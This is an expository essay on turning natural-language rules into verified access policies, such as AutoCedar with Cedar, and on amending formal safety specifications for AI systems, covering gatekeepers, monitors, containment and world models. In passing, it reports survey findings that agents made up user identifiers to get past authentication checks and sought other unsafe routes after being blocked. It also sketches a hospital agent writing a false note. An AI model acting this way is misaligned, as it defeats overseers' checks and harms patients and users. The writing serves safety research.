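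People don't always agree on the translation either. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), two people independently classified rules from software documents and sometimes disagreed about what type of rule a sentence stated. Their agreement scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

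### How AutoCedar settles the meaning first

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system in which a reviewer approves the meaning of the rules before a language model writes the policy. Their running example is an application for sharing music albums. In simplified form, its rules about downloads are:

- Band members may download tracks.
- The producer may download tracks.
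- Nobody may download a track that is under embargo.

AutoCedar starts with the schema, which declares everything a Cedar policy can mention. A language model reads the text in small pieces and proposes schema entries, such as tracks and whether a track is under embargo, and the reviewer approves or rejects them. If a later sentence needs a fact that the schema lacks, AutoCedar proposes adding it, and the reviewer approves or rejects that too.

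AutoCedar then records which requests each sentence governs. Here, the first two sentences describe separate ways to get permission for a download, and the third restricts both. It also records whether the sentences describe all the permitted access to an action or only some of it.

Next, the model turns each sentence into a small condition, such as "the requester is a producer". Before the reviewer sees a condition, automatic checks confirm, among other things, that it allows at least one request, doesn't allow every request it could apply to, and can't cause a runtime error.

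The reviewer matters most for an ambiguous phrase like "band members". It presumably means members of the band that made the album, but a model could write a condition that is true of anyone in any band. This condition would pass all the automatic checks, which, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, detect only conditions that cannot be correct. If the reviewer approves it, later policies will be checked against it. A policy that lets members of another band download the album would then pass, and a policy that admits only the right band would fail.

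From the approved conditions, an ordinary program calculates the floors and ceilings, which are the least and the most that the policy may allow. Each way of getting permission becomes a floor, combined with any restrictions on it. If the sentences describe all the permitted access, the ceiling consists of the floors joined together:

```
floor 1 = bandMember ∧ ¬embargo
floor 2 = producer ∧ ¬embargo
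ceiling = floor 1 ∨ floor 2
```

If the sentences describe all the permitted downloads, the policy must allow exactly those downloads. If they describe only some of the permitted access, only the restrictions become ceilings, meaning upper limits on what the policy may allow.

Finally, a language model writes a policy and the solver checks it. The album example, which also includes a second action, has seven checks: three floors, two ceilings and two tests for runtime errors. AutoCedar tells the model to loosen a policy that misses a floor and to tighten one that exceeds a ceiling. The model also gets a counterexample if there is one, but it can't change the floors or ceilings. If 20 attempts fail, AutoCedar returns no policy.

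The first policy for the album passed every check. To demonstrate a failure, the researchers deleted its embargo rule by hand, and the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo.

In principle, a program could do this last step without a language model, because the calculated floors together already satisfy all the checks and could be used as the policy. The reviewer has already done the hard part, which is settling what the sentences mean.

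### Amending one sentence

AutoCedar keeps a record linking each sentence to the conditions and checks that came from it. Vatsa and colleagues show how a correction would use this record. A reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this particular album. That sentence goes back to the model, and its new condition requires a new entry in the vocabulary, which the reviewer also has to approve. The other conditions stay approved.

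An invented amendment, which is not in the paper, shows what this saves and what it can miss. Suppose the parties change the third rule to "Nobody may download a track that is under embargo unless the label has cleared it." The formula for permitted downloads changes as follows:

```
old:  (bandMember ∨ producer) ∧ ¬embargo
new:  (bandMember ∨ producer) ∧ (¬embargo ∨ cleared)
```

| Part | What happens after the amendment |
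|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The reviewer approves a new fact: whether the label has cleared a track |
| Embargo sentence | The reviewer confirms that it still governs only downloads, and approves its new condition |
| Other sentences | Their conditions keep their approval |
| Floors and ceilings | A program recalculates them |
| Policy | A language model writes a new version, and the solver runs every check again |

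The reviewer has to read one sentence and one new entry, however many other rules there are. But suppose the reviewer earlier approved "band member" to mean anyone in any band. Under the old rule, this mistake let strangers download only tracks that weren't under embargo. Under the new rule, they can also download embargoed tracks that the label has cleared. The amendment makes the old mistake more serious, but the reviewer doesn't see the condition again because its sentence hasn't changed.

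Comparing the old and new policies could help here. The solver would return a download request that the new policy allows and the old one didn't, and the reviewer might notice the mistake if the request happened to come from a musician in another band.

Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated the correction but did not test how well AutoCedar maintains policies as rules change. They did not measure how much reviewing it saves or how often an old approval should have been reconsidered. AutoCedar also can't yet load a revised document. It resumes only from the original text, so somebody has to enter each amendment as a comment on that text.

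### How often the policies are right

The researchers tested AutoCedar in three ways, each starting from a different point. "Direct generation" means that a language model writes the policy without AutoCedar's intermediate steps:

| Test | What AutoCedar receives | AutoCedar's result | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 benchmark tasks | text, vocabulary, floors and ceilings | 221 solved | 85 of a sample of 100 solved |
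| 200 cases with a reference policy | text and vocabulary | 178 equivalent to the reference | 132 equivalent |
| 316 requests based on three real documents | text only | 268 decided correctly | 109 decided correctly |

The benchmark tests only the last step, since the floors and ceilings are given. AutoCedar needed an average of 1.67 attempts and 25 seconds per task with GPT-5.5, and 2.51 attempts and 9 seconds with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 221 tasks, 79 resemble amendments because they change one of eight sample policies, for example by adding a role or removing a restriction. But in these tasks, too, somebody has already worked out what the change means.

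The advice to loosen or tighten helped. On the sample of 100 tasks, repeated attempts with the solver's ordinary output solved 94, while AutoCedar, with its fuller feedback, solved all 100.

The 200 cases are a better test of translation, because AutoCedar had to work out the floors and ceilings itself. In 3 of the 22 unsuccessful cases, it produced no policy. In the other 19, it produced a policy that passed every check but differed from the reference because of errors in the floors and ceilings. In 17 of them, a floor required access that the reference refuses, so the reference policy would have failed AutoCedar's check. The solver worked correctly in these cases, but the floors and ceilings it enforced were based on a misreading of the text. Vatsa and colleagues note that the text in this test is more explicit than real documents, so misreadings may be more common in practice.

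The 316 requests come from documents about course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The two mistakes involved relationships that the documents stated only indirectly. The vocabulary couldn't express the other 46, which shows that a rule can be lost before anyone writes a condition if the necessary terms are missing. Some of these failures came from the documents themselves, where some sentences described workflows instead of permissions and some were inconsistent.

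A broad vocabulary isn't enough either. On the health records, direct generation could express 189 requests, compared with AutoCedar's 181, because it used generic resources and broad actions. But it decided only 51 of them correctly, because these broad terms lose distinctions the rules depend on.

Other studies also find that valid policies are often wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who all worked on AutoCedar too, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 write policies for 375 new scenarios. Over 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check. AutoCedar had generated the checks, and the researchers reviewed only a sample of them, so some correct policies may have failed. If the checks were wrong about as often as in the 200 cases, roughly one time in ten, those errors would explain only a small part of the failures.

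The same study has a more encouraging result for people who amend rules often. The researchers invented an organisation with a fixed vocabulary and six actions, and varied its rules. A small model that had already learned to write Cedar policies solved only 8% of the test cases. After training on 1,024 examples from that organisation, it solved 95%, even though every test case used a combination of rules it hadn't seen before. Translation may therefore become much more reliable if amendments keep to a familiar vocabulary and familiar kinds of rule. However, the training and test cases were synthetic and came from the same process.

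Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested another way of dividing up the work. Their system first extracts parts such as the person, the action and the condition from each sentence, and then writes a policy in Rego. It got 50.3% of 372 policies right, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. A policy counted as right if it compiled, met style rules and passed automatically generated tests, so a policy and its tests could reflect the same misreading of a sentence. One common error they list is turning a rule about "the assigned nurse" into a rule about any nurse, which is the same as the "band member" mistake.

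### When a model does the reviewing

AutoCedar's experiments don't show whether a reviewer would notice a wrong condition. In one of them, 14 people did compare finished policies, and they preferred AutoCedar's to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers.

An organisation with many amendments might want a model to approve the conditions instead. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, which translated the 88-rule medical policy, already uses a model to judge whether each policy matches the text. Cedar's tools first check the policy's form and look for general faults, such as rules that contradict each other. Nobody approves separate floors and ceilings, so the solver has no standard for what this particular policy should allow. The models that write and judge the policies are both from Google's Gemini family, so they may misread a sentence in the same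 way.

Habib and colleagues' system translated 714 sentences into rules and made errors in 31. To find the errors, a program turned each rule back into English, and a model judged whether the original sentence stated that rule. Together with a few fixed checks, this flagged 75 sentences for a person to read, including 26 of the 31 with errors.

That judge was the same model that had translated the sentences. A judge from another model family, used with the same fixed checks, found 24 of the errors, but the first judge had missed only one of these, so together they found 27. All five errors the first judge missed stayed close to the wording of the sentence, and three of them had lost a condition. The "band member" mistake also stays close to the wording. If a program turned the wrong condition back into "band members may download tracks", a model would probably accept it.

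A human reviewer can also know things the text leaves out, such as which band the authors had in mind. When several parties have negotiated a rule, their approval also shows that they accept a particular reading. A model can predict which reading they would accept, but its approval doesn't commit them to it.

### How fast people can review amendments

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) argue in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that language models can't remove the need for people to verify policies. An ordinary program can translate a complete and unambiguous specification, but when the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's reading against. AutoCedar partly addresses this problem by having a model propose precise readings, which a person still has to choose between.

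In one task from the same paper, 41 students and software engineers compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. When they read the policies without help, they took an average of 186 seconds, and only 16 recognised that the change removed no access. With a tool that summarised the differences, they took an average of 106 seconds, and 38 got this right. They had already seen the policies once before using the tool, so practice may explain part of the time saved.

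At 106 seconds per change, one person could review about 270 changes in eight hours without a break. A solver that took 160 milliseconds per check could complete 180,000 checks in that time. Even an instant solver would not let the person review more changes. If 3 in 41 judgements were still wrong, the reviewer would make about 20 mistakes a day. Negotiated rules for AI systems would probably take much longer, because every party would want to review each amendment and any of them could object.

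People can reduce this work by reading only flagged sentences, as in the test by Habib and colleagues, or only what an amendment affects, as with AutoCedar, but then they miss some errors.

A solver can safely replace some of the reading. It can prove that a rewritten policy is equivalent to the old one, which most of the 41 participants failed to recognise without help. It can also prove that an amendment adds no access, so reviewers need to consider only what the amendment removes. People would still have to read amendments meant to allow something new.

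## Amending specifications about effects in the world

A rule about downloads or payments concerns only what somebody may do. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications about what happens as a result, such as whether a person comes to harm. These specifications need a world model that predicts results, and amending such a specification can take much more work than checking a new formula.

### Enforcing a rule and proving that a system obeys it

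After someone amends a cloud access policy, a solver checks it and the enforcement engine then applies it. This requires no new proof about the engine and no proof at all about the people and programs that send requests.

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues define depends on the AI system itself. In their formal definition, a specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a system's behaviour π and a world model m. The number could be the probability that the system harms nobody. The verifier calculates or estimates it, and the system is acceptable if the result lies in a permitted range, for example:

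```
ψ(π, m) ≥ 0.999
```

An amendment to ψ can set off this work:

1. If the new text mentions something that the world model leaves out, such as infections, experts extend the model.
2. The verifier calculates the new number for the existing system.
3. If the number is too low, developers change the system and verify it again.

The specification corresponds to the ceiling in the cloud case, and the AI system corresponds to the policy checked against it. Tightening the specification, like lowering the ceiling, always requires a recheck. In the cloud, the recheck covers a short text in a restricted language, but here it covers an AI system and everything the system may affect. People usually want to tighten the rules after an accident. Loosening the specification is easier, because the old proof still applies if every behaviour that met the old version also meets the new one.

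A gatekeeper that checks an AI system's outputs one at a time avoids part of this work. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees with critics that nobody can prove much about the inner workings of large AI models, but says that the approach doesn't depend on such proofs. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a gatekeeper that requires the AI system to submit a proof with each solution and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is correct.

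With a gatekeeper, an amendment changes the proof that later outputs need, without requiring a new proof about the AI system. But some outputs stay in use for a long time. A program that controls a power grid, for example, may have been proved to meet only the old specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving outputs for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Amendments could take effect at each renewal.

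### What a monitor can enforce

A simpler gatekeeper would need no proofs and would just watch what the AI system does. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run of the system by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
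- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, a narrower meaning of "safety" than the one in AI safety. For a rule R:

```
a run breaks R  ⇒  after some step, every possible continuation breaks R
```

The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. Here is how this applies to four rules for a hospital's AI agent:

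| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no messages after reading a patient's chart | yes | The monitor can block the message |
| Let nobody infer a diagnosis from the agent's messages | not exactly | It depends on what the agent would have sent if the diagnosis had been different |
| Answer every urgent request eventually | no | However long the delay, an answer could still come |
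| Answer every urgent request within ten minutes | no | The monitor can't stop the clock |

The hospital could replace the second rule with a stricter one, such as the first rule, but this would also block harmless messages. The last rule is a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. If the limit were ten program steps instead of ten minutes, the monitor could enforce it by halting the agent, but the patient would then get no answer.

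*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends these results to AI agents that use tools. One example is an assistant with three rules: send no private information to unapproved recipients, pay no recipient more than a set amount per day, and send nothing after the user withdraws permission. An ordinary program can check the last two exactly. The first depends on judging what an e-mail contains, and any classifier that does this will sometimes be wrong. Ray's proof that a gate can enforce such a rule assumes that the gate receives correct judgements of this kind.

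"Do not endanger hospital patients" is harder still. A monitor can detect when the agent orders a drug, but any harm happens later, in the patient's body, where the monitor can't undo it, so the monitor needs a prediction of the risk. It can easily enforce the rule "refuse any order with a predicted risk above the limit", but how well this rule protects patients depends on how accurate the predictions are.

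### A payment limit and a rule about harm

Suppose a shop lowers its agent's payment limit from $200 to $150. The amendment is safe with respect to the old limit if this holds for every amount:

```
amount < 150  ⇒  amount < 200
```

The solver needs to know nothing about customers, banks or what people do with the money.

For the hospital rule, people first have to decide what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. They also have to choose a period, an acceptable probability and something to compare the risk with. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. With invented numbers, the rule could be:

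```
P(serious harm within a day, if the agent's order goes ahead)
  − P(serious harm within a day, if nobody acts)  ≤  0.0001
```

A rule that compares treatment only with no treatment can permit avoidable harm. If a patient has a 60% risk of serious harm without treatment, a treatment with a 5% risk passes, even if another available treatment has a risk of only 1%. The parties could amend the rule to compare each order with the best alternative, but the world model would have to predict the results of every alternative.

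The period matters too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model for n steps, then the system meets it in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

Suppose each step is an hour and ε is 0.1%. The guarantee is 97.6% for a day and 84.5% for a week, so changing "day" to "week" in the rule weakens it considerably. Neither guarantee comes close to limiting the chance of failure to one in ten thousand. To guarantee 99.99% for a single day, the chance of a model error would have to be below about 1 in 240,000 per hour.

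Some amendments might not appear in a specification's text. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications in which a neural network decides whether a human concept applies, such as whether a patient is in distress. If developers retrain the network, the same words can cover different cases, and comparing the old and new texts would show no change.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules, and that accurate data on starting conditions would be hard to get anyway. Dickson also criticises supporters for promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't need a failure rate of zero. This correction is fair, but someone still has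 to work out those probabilities.

Ammann replies to the critics that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people in a similar way, by listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

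The two sides disagree sharply about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body. Ammann proposes a cautious shortcut that treats a virus as harmless only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Allowing those therapies would require an amendment that distinguishes helpful from harmful cell entry, which would need a much more detailed model.

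Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological specifications of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds adds that supporters cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important.

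Ammann concedes part of this in the reply, which lists chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do as poor fits, and electricity grids and supply chains as better ones. A hospital has both kinds of problem. Engineers understand its pumps and power supply well, but harm to patients also depends on individual bodies and on the decisions of staff. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about a general rule against endangering patients, but narrower rules about particular machines look more achievable.

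### Restricting specifications to actions

For biology, Omohundro proposes avoiding the prediction. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would let a DNA synthesis machine make only those. Adding or removing a sequence is then as easy to check as a change to a cloud policy. The board still has to judge a sequence's effects, but it does so before adding the sequence to the list.

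*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how strong this approach can be. It treats the AI model as a procedure that may return any action, and proves that the software around the model never carries out a forbidden action. The proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. An agent built with it can read files only in a chosen folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it would also hold for a far more capable or hostile one.

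Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most feared failures depend on such actions. An AI system can't copy its own weights to an outside computer, make irreversible payments or tamper with its monitoring unless some software carries out the action. For agents with narrow jobs, this approach already covers a lot, since ordinary code could enforce 74% of the rules Hong and colleagues classified.

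The proof applies only if every effect passes through the checked software, and only if that software offers a narrow set of actions. If one of those actions is "run any command", the guarantee rules out little. Moon and Varshney also exclude honesty and manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting what the AI system writes.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing rules for agents, identifies a gap between safe actions and safe tasks that no current system bridges reliably at scale. It reports that agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and that, after a check blocked them, they found other unsafe routes.

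Suppose the hospital's agent is allowed to order approved drugs and write notes to nurses. It writes a convincing but false note saying that a patient needs no more monitoring, and the patient gets worse overnight. All of the agent's actions were on the approved list, so they passed every formal check.

Ammann offers a partial remedy for hidden messages in an AI system's answers. If the system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can choose only between giving that solution and giving none. This could work for a problem with a single right answer, but a note about a patient can be worded in many acceptable ways.

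### Keeping a stable core under a changeable layer

Another option is to keep a detailed specification of harm that rarely changes, and to put the rules that change often in a separate, simpler layer. Designs for control systems already use layers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a full rulebook for the situations its designers planned for, and a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains in all others. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to prove that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next few steps, not that the advanced one is always safe.

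These designs deal with unexpected situations, but people could use layers for amendments too. Between the core and the changeable rules they would put a ceiling on actions:

```
changeable rules ⇒ ceiling              a solver checks this after each amendment
ceiling ⇒ core, in the world model      experts prove this once
```

Suppose the core requires an AI system that gives insulin to keep the risk of dangerously low blood sugar under a certain limit. Using a model of the human body, experts prove that any series of doses below 10 units an hour keeps the risk under that limit. (The numbers are invented.) If doctors change the maximum dose from 8 units to 6 or 9, a solver can immediately confirm that the new rule still keeps doses below 10. The experts would be needed again only if somebody wanted to allow a dose the proof doesn't cover, such as 12.

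This keeps most of the speed of the cloud checks and still connects the rules to an effect in the world. It could also suit parties who don't trust one another, because each could add its own restrictions without weakening anyone else's guarantee. Schneider shows that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, and that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules.

That only works for rules against doing something. The hospital would also need a lower limit, such as a minimum dose for patients who need insulin, and no monitor can make sure the dose arrives on time.

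The design also assumes that the core stays the same, although the core contains the words people are most likely to dispute. If the parties redefine harm, the experts have to start again. The ceiling has to be safe for every patient in the model, so it may be too low for some of them.

The experts' proof could also be correct for a model that is wrong. If the model leaves out patients with kidney disease, whose bodies clear insulin more slowly, a dose below the ceiling could still harm them. The solver would approve each new limit under 10 units, and every amendment would keep the same mistake. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of research on such models, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors elsewhere in the system can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when developers update it.

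### Changing only the numbers in a template

The parties could instead agree on fixed wording and negotiate only the numbers, as in "pay no recipient more than N dollars a day". Ray's results support keeping such templates simple. A program can always determine whether a rule is trivial when the rule's totals only go up, as with daily caps, but no procedure can answer even this question in every case for rules with two totals that can also go down.

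Templates can also make some rules about effects easy to amend. The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues define produces a number, and the parties may want to change only the range of acceptable numbers. Suppose the verifier has proved that the probability of serious harm is at most 3 in 100,000:

| New limit per 100,000 | Result for the existing system |
|---|---|
| 5, down from 10 | It passes without a new calculation |
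| 1, down from 10 | The old result doesn't settle the matter |

In the first case, the amendment is as quick to check as a lower payment limit, even though the rule is about harm. In the second case, the true risk might still be below the new limit, so the parties could ask for a more precise calculation before asking developers to change the system.

This makes templates attractive when people agree on what harm means but often change their minds about how much risk to accept. Templates work less well when the number is a threshold for a classifier. Ray shows that, for a given classifier, people can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more harmless actions. Records of past behaviour may not show where this limit lies, because an agent may act differently after being blocked. Testing a new threshold without enforcing it, as AWS recommends, could therefore mislead a company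 about what will happen when it enforces the threshold.

A template may also fail to cover what an AI system does. Moon and Varshney had language models write formal specifications from a template, but the template had no field for some important effects of one agent. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the closest field empty. The rule about that field then held automatically, just as "every file the agent reads is in the approved folder" holds for an agent that reads no files. The specification passed all three quality checks and the final proof. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can happen.

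The same could happen after years of successful amendments. Suppose the hospital's template limits drug doses, and the hospital later lets its AI system adjust ventilators too. The parties could lower every dose limit, with a solver approving each change, and none of this would affect how the system controls a patient's breathing.

### Accepting slower checks for richer rules

The parties could also keep their detailed specifications and wait longer for each check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank many kinds of verification between informal tests and complete proofs, including methods that give better estimates the longer they run. With these methods, the parties could get a rough estimate for an amendment on the first day and a firmer one later. Ammann warns that such an early estimate may be unreliable, because the search may not yet have found an important case.

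AI may shorten the wait. The ARIA programme that Ammann directs is funding tools that let many AI agents search for proofs at once. Ammann also proposes a database that can check new facts without rechecking the old ones. Some of the proofs would rely on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, engineers can prove that a system settles down by finding a quantity that, like height on a hill, keeps falling until the system comes to rest. AI can search for the certificate, and a small program can check it.

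The programme moved £18 million into these tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had turned to strengthening society's defences, starting with cybersecurity.

Even unlimited computing power would leave some gaps in verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can confirm every case that complies with a policy, because some are too complex. This problem is limited in practice because a sound verifier would reject some safe systems but wouldn't approve unsafe ones, and developers can try to build systems that are easier to verify.

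A more serious objection, from Dickson, is that the hardest work comes before the proof, in writing the model and the specification. Ammann accepts in the plan that trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and that people have to examine these carefully.

Keeping the old rule in force while verifying a new one can be dangerous. If the hospital discovers that two drugs are deadly together, it can't spend months verifying a better definition of harm before it acts. It could immediately forbid the AI system to order both for the same patient, and replace this crude rule once the better definition passes verification. Before forbidding the combination, it would have to make sure that no patient depends on it.

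A slow check can still approve something harmful if the world has changed since experts built the model. The hospital might buy new pumps that deliver drugs faster, and a proof about the old pumps would then no longer protect patients. Dalrymple et al. and Ammann both recommend monitoring whether the model's predictions match what happens, and switching to a backup system when they don't.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and such monitoring tests whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds calls the monitoring an excellent idea but overlooks this condition when he says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, monitoring may not reveal that the pumps are too fast until a patient reacts to an overdose. And if the specification covers only physical injury, the AI system could cause patients severe distress while the model's predictions were all correct, so the monitor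 would detect no error.
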